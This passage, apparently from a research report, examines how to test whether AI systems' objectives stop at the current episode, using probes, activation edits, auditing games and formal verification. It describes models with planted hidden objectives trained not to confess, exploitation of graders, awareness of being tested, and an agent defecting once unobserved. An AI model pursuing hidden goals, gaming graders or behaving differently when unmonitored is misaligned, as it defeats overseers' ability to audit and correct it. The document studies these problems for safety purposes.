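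One of the researchers, replying to a reader, also thought it helped that developers had not yet put much training pressure on models to resist this technique, but admitted that even current models could probably learn to spot false facts of this kind. If a developer trained a model to do this, the check with a payoff inside the boundary might not expose the problem, because a patient model could respond normally to the harmless belief and hide only its interest in later payoffs.

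## Looking for later payoffs in a network's internal activity

An outsider with access to a network's weights can study its choices and also look inside the network for a later payoff that influences them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a stated quantity from the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token. To build one, a tester runs the network on many prompts for which they know the quantity, records the activations, and fits a simple formula that predicts the quantity from them.

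When a probe finds information about the future, the network may only be representing it, as any network must to process a sentence about 2040. The network may also be computing something now that it will use a few words later. Or it may predict a payoff beyond the boundary and choose its action because of that payoff. Only this last case counts against a claim that the objective is local. For example, if a coding assistant's prompt says that writing notes will earn the next copy of the assistant 100 points, the assistant has to represent those points to process the prompt, whether or not they affect what it does.

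### Preparing for later words

Probes can partly predict a language model's later tokens from its activations at the current one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the current token that will help with a later one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

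As mentioned in the first section, ordinary training encourages such preparation. The update for the computation at token *i* adds up its effects on the prediction error there and at every later token:

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

Here ℓ_j is the error at token *j*, and θ_i denotes the parameters as used at token *i*. The terms with *j* > *i* reward preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed those terms, so training adjusted the computation at each token only to improve the prediction at that token. The model could still read its activations from earlier tokens, but training had not shaped them for later use. If pre-caching matters, a model trained this way should do worse.

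Myopic training did much worse on an artificial task designed to require pre-caching. Some of the answers depended on a difficult function of each of the last ten inputs, and a two-layer network could produce them only by computing the function as each input arrived and storing the result. The error was below 0.1 with ordinary training and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. A network that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

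On ordinary English text, the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the current token, and then fell behind. The gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so they may well do more pre-caching.

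Pre-caching would refute a claim that a model's objectives are limited to the current token. It would not show whether they stop at the end of a conversation, because the training that produces pre-caching rewards preparation only within one stretch of text, which was 64 tokens long in these experiments.

### Plans within one poem or one game

A model can also plan towards a specific word. In 2025, Anthropic traced the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, at the line break the model was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it", and it wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (2026) compares implicit planning across several language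 models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings in networks that play games. In Othello, researchers could read the state of the board from a network's activations, and editing that representation changed the moves the network predicted. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found spatial layouts and multi-step plans inside language models navigating a grid.

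Language models also seem to estimate their own chance of success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict, before a model had written any of its answer to a question, whether the answer would be correct. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. In one 7-billion-parameter model, they then set the most important 1% of a layer's neurons to zero. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Recall of facts was largely unaffected in the layer they checked. Xu and colleagues consider this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the effect may have come from removing neurons with unusually large activations.

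An expected chance of success is closer to a payoff than a planned rhyme is, but it is the payoff for the current answer. The formula used to train this probe also contains a discount factor, but this is not a property of the model, because the researchers choose it and the probe learns to predict reward discounted at that rate.

None of these findings shows that a system cares about anything beyond the current episode. The rhyme comes at the end of the next line, checkmate at the end of the game, and the correct answer at the end of the response. Training can reward all of them within one episode, so a system that cared about nothing after the episode could still learn to plan for them.

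### Changing the payoff inside the network

To find out whether a represented payoff affects the choice, a tester has to change it. For the coding assistant that can write notes for its next copy, the test could go as follows:

1. Vary the number of points the notes will earn the next copy, and train a probe to read that number from the assistant's activations.
2. Take a prompt in which the notes will earn the next copy nothing, and edit the activations to represent 100 points instead.
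3. Check whether the assistant becomes more likely to write the notes.
4. Repeat the experiment with notes that will help in the second half of the current task.

If the edit changes the choice when the notes help with the current task but not when they help the next copy, this is evidence that the objective stops at the end of the task. If it changes the choice in both cases, the later payoff is influencing the assistant's choice. If it changes the choice in neither case, the method has probably failed.

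A tester could get much of this information by changing the number in the prompt, as in the behavioural tests above, but a prompt about points for later copies may look like a test to the model. Editing the network's internal activity during ordinary work adds no suspicious text, although a capable model might notice the edit.

Editing could also distinguish some explanations that behaviour alone cannot. An assistant trained with MONA might write useful notes only because it expects its overseer to approve of them. To check, the tester could raise the assistant's representation of the payoff to the next copy while holding its representation of approval fixed. If the assistant then writes more notes, approval isn't its only reason. The tester would need to find the representation of approval as well, and edit one without disturbing the other. Researchers don't appear to have tried this for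 payoffs beyond an episode.

Luo and colleagues did something similar for payoffs inside an episode, and their results show how easily the editing step can go wrong. They studied three open-weight language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one environment, the model had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. It could see only the cells next to it but kept a record of those it had already seen. The researchers defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining path on the map known so far. A probe could read the values of all four moves from the model's activations, and it ranked them correctly even when an obstacle forced the model to move away from the goal.

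The models often chose a worse move anyway. In 34% to 58% of the positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move and the model did not choose it. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move and the probe did not identify it. In a simulated online shop, where a model had to choose which product to click on, these figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. Part of this gap might come from the probe. Wu and colleagues warn that a probe trained on correct answers can learn some of the task itself.

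Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe used to read the values had little or no consistent effect. They also compared pairs of almost identical maps, in which one cell was blocked in the first map and free in the second, to learn how the activations normally change when the values change. Edits based on this changed the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Random edits of the same size did not have the same consistent effect.

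When the researchers used these edits to favour the moves the probe ranked highest, the smallest model reached the goal in 30% of the test maps, up from 14%. The other two improved by 6 and 9 percentage points. So the value of a move could influence the choice, but a tester who pushed only in the probe's direction might have concluded that it couldn't. The same mistake about a payoff beyond the boundary would make a far-sighted system look local. The tester should therefore build the edit from matched prompts and show that the method works for a payoff inside the boundary before testing one beyond it.

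### Finding and steering time preference

Researchers have used probes and edits to study patience more directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B pairs of short-term and long-term answers to the same question. For example, a question about planning an initiative had one answer about the next 30 days and another about the next ten years. The researchers averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Using this direction, they correctly classified 96% of the answers to new questions, and 77% in a set without explicit references to time.

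They then added the direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model chose between answers. On 100 new questions, the model normally chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. With the strongest edits to layer 44 of 64, the rate rose to 93% or fell to 34%. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 5.6 percentage points.

The effect carried over to questions about money. A user asked whether to take one sum now or another an hour to ten years later. On average, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large before the model recommended waiting. In another set of edits, made to layer 40, steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34 and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12.

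Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran similar experiments on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Their best probe distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, but steering there had only a weak effect. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it made the long-term answer up to about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. As described earlier, this model chose money arriving after its deadline about half the time, so it could represent the difference between short and long horizons almost perfectly and still not use a deadline to choose sensibly.

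Either direction may represent more than time. As Mráz and Shenk point out, long-term answers also tend to be more abstract, while short-term ones tend to be more urgent and practical. Their strongest edits in the experiment with paired answers were large, at 36% to 63% of the normal size of the activations. A large enough edit can change a choice that doesn't usually depend on the direction. To show that the choice does depend on it, one would have to remove the direction in normal use and see whether the model became less sensitive to delay.

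The model doesn't receive any of the money in these experiments, just as with the questionnaires described earlier, so they don't test for a myopic objective. Researchers could use the same methods to get evidence about the model's own objective by comparing payoffs to its later copies with equal payoffs to an unrelated model, as in the finetuning design from the previous section.

### Auditing games with planted objectives

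Auditing games test whether methods like these can find a deliberately hidden objective. One group trains a model to have a secret objective or behaviour, and another tries to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its work was scored. A game with human auditors is hard to repeat, because the auditors know the answer afterwards.

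Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden, succeeding if any guess was right.

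With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58% without using the model's internal activity. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or begin its answer with particular words, while a second AI system generated many different prompts. These tools required more control over the model's input than a customer gets from an ordinary chat window.

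Tools that needed the weights helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations and had received the same training against confession. When that training was stronger, the tools did about 4 percentage points worse on average than chat alone.

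The agent did worse with extra access partly because it followed false leads. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, for example, the models often confessed to misbehaviour that nobody had planted. In other cases, the tools produced good evidence but the agent failed to understand it. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools, so these results do not set an upper limit on what access to weights can reveal.

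Access to internal activity seems to matter more when a model's outputs look normal. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested auditors on a manipulation designed to produce plausible outputs. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability of ranking a manipulated case above a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Adding access to the score behind the prediction, and then to the hidden layers, raised the average AUROC by about 0.19 in total.

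In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor without access to internal activity was more successful when a model explicitly used its planted bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Such an auditor would have more trouble with a far-sighted system that behaves like a local one and doesn't write down its reasons than with a model that flatters everyone.

None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench was a difference in horizon. A few could have later effects, such as hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model believes will become training data. But the researchers trained the model to insert these messages, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it does so to bring about those effects. A test of horizon would need pairs of models that behaved alike in ordinary work, one with objectives limited to the current task and the other with objectives that also covered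 later tasks. Auditors would then have to identify which was which. This would measure how well the methods identify planted objectives, but they might do worse on objectives that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains in auditing games carry over to such cases.

### Monitoring a model's awareness of its grader

Some developers already monitor internal activity for signs that a model is thinking about how its work will be scored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes such a check on reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Using a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic also found some awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled, including some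 in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

The two percentages measure different things, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to exploit it. For awareness that seemed exploitative, the internal figure was about 0.5%, still about five times the rate in the written reasoning, though it included some cases that Anthropic considered benign. The 5% may be an underestimate, because Anthropic sampled only some of the tokens in each transcript. It might also be too high if the tool sometimes mistakes a related idea for awareness of a grader.

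A model's awareness of a grader, like the grader gap in the previous section, doesn't show how far its objective extends. Finding out would require a monitor to detect what the model expects to follow from the score, and an intervention to show that this expectation affects its behaviour.

Another experiment on Opus 4.8 shows why such interventions need controls. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, behaviours such as cooperating with misuse and unprompted deception increased moderately. Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have had no meaning. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's explicit mentions of being tested about as much as suppressing the real representations did. A change after an edit may therefore come from disturbing the network in general rather than from removing the idea the tester targeted.

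### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

The more reliably a method detects far-sighted systems, the more a negative result suggests that a system is local. The formula for a pass in the previous section applies here, with *s* as the chance that the method misses a far-sighted system. If the method found such systems 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a negative result would raise the probability that a system is local from 50% to about 70%. If it found them 22.2% of the time, the average success rate across tools for the hardest group of models in that benchmark, the probability would rise only to about 56%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for hidden differences in horizon, so it could be higher or lower than either of these rates.

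A goal may be inactive on the inputs the tester tries. Several of the AuditBench tools examined activations on 50 generic prompts. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the tools that used internal activity helped the agent find it. Similarly, a system might represent later copies of itself only when it finds a way to send them a message. If this never happens in the test, its activations may show no later payoff. Only a method that covers every possible input, such as the proofs discussed in the next section, could avoid this problem.

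The network may also represent the payoff in a form the probe can't detect. Most of the probes above are linear, so they detect quantities that increase steadily in one direction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons in Qwen3-4B lie along a curve. The direction representing them also varies between positions in the prompt until the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A linear probe trained at the wrong token could easily miss the time horizons.

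There may also be no single payoff to find. A coding assistant might have learned to leave notes, keep files tidy, avoid annoying its overseer and preserve its own access to tools. Together these habits could help later copies a great deal, even if the assistant never estimated the benefit. The Q-learning agent described earlier cooperated with its future self although its estimates contained no future reward, so a probe for future reward would have found nothing. Such a system may have no far-sighted objective, but it could still behave in some of the ways its users hoped a local objective would rule out.

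### Whether goals are in the eye of the interpreter

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a goal inside a network at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. They think such a measurement shows only how well a particular model of agents and goals fits the system.

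One of their arguments is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also ask whether the mouse would still go for cheese that it could eat only later. Its path may fit all of these descriptions, including ones with different time horizons. As discussed earlier, claims about myopia have the same problem.

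Looking inside a network may not reveal its goal. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese while representing only something yellow. Similarly, an assistant could serve its later copies by pursuing a tidy codebase, without representing those copies.

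Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there was enough data to judge, the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights.

That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. The networks were linear, so multiplying their layers together would reduce each one to a single simple rule, and those rules might well have revealed the task. One could also run the networks on examples from both tasks. The experiment does show that a classifier can fail to detect something in raw weights that affects the network's behavior, which is another reason not to rely on a negative result.

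A better reply to the general argument is that an intervention tests a claim about cause and effect. Suppose the coding assistant writes notes when researchers change its internal representation of the next copy's payoff from 0 to 100 points, but not when they make an equally large edit to something irrelevant. A regulator could use this result to reject the claim that the assistant ignores later copies, even if no one has settled whether the payoff counts as a goal or what it means to want something.

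The tester still has to interpret what the edited activations represent. The direction that Mráz and Shenk found changes choices, but it might represent either a long horizon or a more abstract way of talking. Testing it on choices about money narrowed the possibilities, because those questions had a different form from the ones used to find the direction. A tester could also check, across many tasks and wordings, whether an edit to the next copy's payoff has the same effect as changing the number of points in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

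## What can be proved about a design and about trained weights

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas behavioural tests and probes cover only the inputs that a tester tries. A system therefore cannot get around such a proof by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Some proofs are about a design, and show that an agent with a given objective would have no reason to influence some part of the world. Others are about the weights of a trained network, and show that its output stays the same whatever values some of its inputs take.

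### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decisions, the quantities it tries to maximize (its utilities), and anything else that matters. An arrow means one node directly affects another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence.

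In the diagram for the button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, one arrow runs from the decision to the present reward. Another runs from the decision to the next episode's state, and a third runs from that state to the next episode's reward. If the agent wants both rewards, both are utility nodes, and a path runs from the decision through the next episode to a utility node. If the agent wants only the present reward, the later reward is an ordinary node, so the path through the next episode is still there but doesn't end in a utility node.

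To make this exact, Everitt and colleagues ask what would happen if a variable X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while the agent's actual decision affected everything else as usual. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if this would change its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows:

E[utility with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[utility]

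They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. The proof of the "only if" direction is short. Without such a path, either the decision doesn't affect X, so X has the same value under *d*, or X doesn't affect any utility, so its value makes no difference. Either way, the two expectations are equal.

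The theorem is more useful for ruling out incentives than for finding them. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numerical values are. But a path can exist without an incentive, because the arrows don't show the size of an effect. For example, the path would still be there if the later penalty were zero.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a recommender that, like the one described earlier, could earn more clicks by making its users more predictable. In the diagram, a path runs from the posts through the users' opinions to the clicks. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions would then earn the system nothing. This works only if the model accurately predicts what users with their original preferences would click. If earlier posts had already changed the opinions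 of the users in its training data, the reward would reflect those changes.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram, and it is easy to draw the wrong one. Suppose the agent is one of many copies, and the penalty in its own episode depends on whether its predecessor pressed. If each copy's decision has its own node, no arrow runs from this agent's decision to its predecessor's, because the predecessor has already acted. But if the decision node represents the policy that all the copies share, a path runs from that node through the predecessor's choice to this agent's reward. The superrational agents described earlier would choose as if the second diagram were correct.

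A correct diagram can also mislead readers about how the agent will behave. The diagram for an agent trained with MONA to want its overseer's approval has no path through the actual next episode, because approval depends on the overseer's forecast of that episode. The theorem correctly implies that the agent has no incentive to change the next episode, but the agent will still do whatever improves the forecast, which looks much the same to a customer as trying to change the episode itself.

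### Removing an incentive that the environment creates

Designers can't always remove an unwanted path by leaving something out of the reward. A recommender that earns reward only for clicks still has a reason to change opinions, because opinions affect clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing how the agent evaluates its actions instead. They start by marking some part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then estimates how each action would turn out if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. In symbols, it maximises

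U(*a*, Z_ā)

where *a* is the action it is considering, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the delicate part of the world as it would be after ā. Nothing the agent does can change Z_ā, so this calculation has no path from its action through the delicate part to its utility.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream is worth 1 if the agent takes the long way and 10 if it takes the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing doesn't increase a plan's value, and the agent takes the long way. But it does take the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of moving at random, it sometimes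 pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

The button can work the same way. Suppose an agent cares about both episodes equally and so normally values pressing at 1 − 10 = −9. If its designers mark the next episode as delicate, with refraining as the default, the agent evaluates pressing as if it had no effect on that episode. Pressing is then worth 1 and refraining 0, so the agent presses even though it still cares about reward in the next episode.

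To use this method, the agent or its designers have to estimate what would have happened under the default. For more than a single step, they can't do this from experiments alone and need a good simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy where possible. Otherwise, designers could use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or hold that part at its present value.

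The bigger difficulty is that an agent with no reason to change something may change it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation also helps explain why context swapping, the earlier remedy, had worked poorly here. Swapping slowed learning at first, and so slowed the drift, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

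The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think stability is hard to prove, and that it is an empirical matter and a question of degree. So even with a perfect proof about incentives, someone would still have to check by observation how stable the delicate part is.

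### An agent that assumes it cannot influence other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* removes paths in a more general way. An ordinary causal agent predicts the effects of each action and picks the action with the best ones. An LCDT (lonely causal decision theory) agent does the same, but first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other agent's decision and uses a fixed guess for each of those other decisions. It therefore chooses as if its actions could not influence what people, other AI systems or its own later self decide.

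The purpose is to make deception pointless. In one of the post's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer sees its choice, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the game in both cases. Cooperating moves the agent on to the next step, and cooperating at the last step earns nothing. Suppose there is one step of each kind and the agent chooses in advance to defect with probability *q*. It can expect

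*q* + 4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is highest at *q* = 5/8. It therefore cooperates three times in eight, for the sake of the larger payoff in deployment. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect what the overseer does, so it doesn't care what it does in training. In deployment it prefers to defect. Since it can't tell which it is in, it always defects, and the overseer catches it at the first step.

This makes an LCDT agent much less useful. If a person has to approve its answer, the agent assumes that the answer won't affect the verdict, so it has no preference between answers. For the same reason, it wouldn't ask someone to open a door. The post suggests using such agents to imitate or simulate people, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

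Despite the post's title, LCDT makes an objective local with respect to other agents but not myopic, because it doesn't limit the objective in time. An LCDT agent that cares about the distant future could still build an automatic factory that runs for a century, since no other agent's decision lies on the causal path from its action to that outcome. If pressing the button mechanically causes a penalty in the next episode, an agent that cares about that penalty won't press the button. The agent could also start a long plan if its fixed guess was that its later self would continue it.

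Even that limit has gaps. The agent could swap the wires behind two buttons before a person presses one, changing the effect of the person's choice but not the choice itself. More seriously, LCDT needs a model of the world that labels every agent in it. If the model describes a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of them labeled as an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links to that person and its guarantees no longer hold.

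### Why these theorems don't bind a trained network

These theorems are all about an ideal agent that maximises the utility in the diagram, and a trained network may not be such an agent. If the diagram describes the training process, its utility is the reward, and as the coin example showed, a network can earn reward while learning a different objective. The LCDT post avoids this problem by stipulating that its utilities are the agent's own, not training rewards. But somebody still has to produce a network that has that utility and reasons by LCDT, and check that it does.

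Trained networks are also not optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't limit what they do. A coding assistant with no incentive to help later copies of itself may still write notes that help them, because programmers write notes. Conversely, the diagram may contain an incentive that training never teaches the system to act on, as happened with most of the ordinary learners in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

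The theorems apply more directly to a planner that programmers wrote by hand. If the code removes certain arrows from an explicit model and then uses that model to calculate the consequences of each action, the agent chooses as the theorem describes, as far as the model is right. Today's language models don't work like this, so a builder's diagram of one is evidence about what training encouraged. An outsider should give it about as much weight as an honest account of the training rewards.

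### Stating locality as a property of the weights

A proof about the finished network holds whether or not training produced what the designers intended. The property to be proved must be one a computer can check, and the closest such property to locality is non-interference. In computer security, for example, non-interference guarantees that secret data have no effect on what an outsider can see.

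Divide the system's input into *x*, which describes the present task, and *z*, which describes payoffs beyond the boundary. Let π(*a* | *x*, *z*) be the probability that the system takes action *a*. Non-interference holds if

π(*a* | *x*, *z*) = π(*a* | *x*, *z*′)

for every action *a*, every *x*, and every pair *z* and *z*′. In words, changing the information about later payoffs never changes what the system does.

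Everitt and colleagues discuss a closely related property called counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's race or gender would not have changed the decision about them. In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model isn't given an applicant's race, but it is given their school, which their race may have affected, so its predictions can still depend on race. Counterfactual fairness accounts for this indirect influence because the school changes along with the race. Non-interference keeps *x* fixed while *z* changes, so it would miss this kind of influence.

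A small example shows what a proof of non-interference can establish. Suppose a system presses the button whenever

1 − *w* × (later cost) > 0

and that *w*, the weight it gives to later payoffs, is 0.05. If the later cost can be anything from 0 to 10, the left-hand side is smallest at 10, where it equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is still positive, so the system presses at every cost in the range. That is a complete proof, and it covers infinitely many cases without a single trial.

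The proof fails if the range extends to 30. The left-hand side is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the system presses at a cost of 0 and refrains at a cost of 30, changing its choice at 20. Someone who read only that the system "provably ignores later costs" would have been misled, because the proof covered costs up to 10 and the system always gave later costs some weight.

A stricter version of the property would have exposed this. Suppose the system presses with a probability given by the standard logistic function of the same score, instead of always choosing the better option. It then presses about 73% of the time at a later cost of 0 and about 62% of the time at a cost of 10. The probabilities differ, so non-interference fails even within the smaller range. A regulator should therefore ask for a proof about the network's scores or probabilities, with a stated limit on how much they may change.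 A proof about only the final choice can miss a preference that is too weak to change that choice until the stakes are higher.

### How a verifier checks every input

Real networks have too many steps to work out the smallest value by hand, so programs called verifiers do it, mostly by bound propagation. A verifier starts with the range of each input, calculates the range that each neuron in the first layer can take, uses those ranges to do the same for the next layer, and continues to the output. If the output's range lies entirely on the safe side, the property holds for every input in the original range.

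The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. Suppose a tiny network takes a later cost *z* between 0 and 10. Two neurons each calculate 0.2*z*, and the output is 1 plus one of them minus the other, so it is always 1 regardless of *z*. But a simple verifier tracks only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 2. It must allow for one being 0 while the other is 2, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 3. If the system presses when the output is positive, the verifier can't prove that it always presses.

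One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the input range into parts and check each one. If *z* lies between 0 and 2.5, each neuron lies between 0 and 0.5, so the output must be between 0.5 and 1.5. The output has the same bounds in the other three quarters of the range, and the four results together prove the property. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting the ranges of ten inputs into quarters produces 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The best verifiers also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which would show at once that the two neurons in this example cancel out.

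*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between verifiers. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violated it. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

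| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify that a simple control system stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Classify small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
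| Generate road scenes and judge their distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some problems took days and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The team behind the second-place program wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, so progress may well speed up.

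As the last two rows suggest, a problem's difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. It also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much. Many of the image problems require checking only whether slight changes to a single picture could change its label. Non-interference is more demanding because it has to hold for every *x*. The control systems in the first row come closest to that requirement, since their property has to hold across the whole range of states, but those networks are tiny.

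Language models are transformers, and the competition's benchmark of pure vision transformers used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers gave them two or three layers because transformers are difficult to verify, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The 70-billion-parameter model in the auditing games described earlier is more than 900,000 times as large as these networks.

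Non-interference also compares two runs of the same network. The competition's old format for stating properties couldn't express this directly, but a new one, released in 2026, can. Some of the benchmarks already include related properties, such as the requirement that a larger input to a database network always produce a larger output. So the format is no longer the obstacle to proving non-interference for small networks.

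Builders could make verification easier by training their networks for it, but this has limits too. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran the winning program on 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained this way, and 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Accuracy also varied with the size of the changes a network was trained to resist. One design classified 84% of its test images correctly when trained on small changes, but only 57% when the changes were four times as large.

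An outsider who receives a proof also needs to know which program checked it, because verifiers can make mistakes. Several programs in the competition gave wrong answers or claimed to have found a violation without supplying a valid example. One did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug, and the winner did so once. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check. A regulator could then check a builder's proof without trusting the builder's verifier, but the proof would still cover only the weights the builder had supplied.

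### What non-interference leaves out

A proof covers only the payoffs listed in *z*. If *z* is the number of points that a coding assistant's notes will earn for the next copy, the proof doesn't show whether the assistant cares about being retrained or replaced. Tests have the same limit, because testers must choose which later payoff to offer.

The input may also reveal later effects without stating them. The toy example supplies the later cost as a separate number, but a language model reads ordinary text. From "the next release is on Friday", it may infer that another version will soon take over. That sentence could be part of *x*, since the present task may depend on it, so a prompt can't be cleanly divided into words about the present and words about the future.

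One of the competition's benchmarks shows how hard it is to state such a property for text. Its networks sort sentences into two classes, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Because a verifier works with ranges of numbers, the researchers first used a language model to turn each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then drew a box around those lists. The verifier checks that a small classifier puts everything in the box in the same class. It doesn't check the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording the researchers didn't include may lie outside the box.

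Non-interference can also hold for a system whose objectives extend beyond the current episode. Suppose an agent always assumes that pressing the button brings a later penalty of 10, whatever the notice beside it shows. The agent never presses, and a verifier could prove that its choice never depends on *z*, even though it refrains because of the next episode. Similarly, an assistant might write notes in every task because it has learned that notes usually help later copies.

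A system with a myopic objective can also lack the property. For example, an assistant that wants its overseer's approval may respond to a later payoff because it expects the overseer to care about it. So the property is neither necessary nor sufficient for a local objective. A proof does rule out the system adjusting its behaviour to particular information about particular later payoffs. That result is narrower than the builder's claim, but within its stated range it is much more certain than anything a test could show.

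### Limits that better verifiers cannot remove

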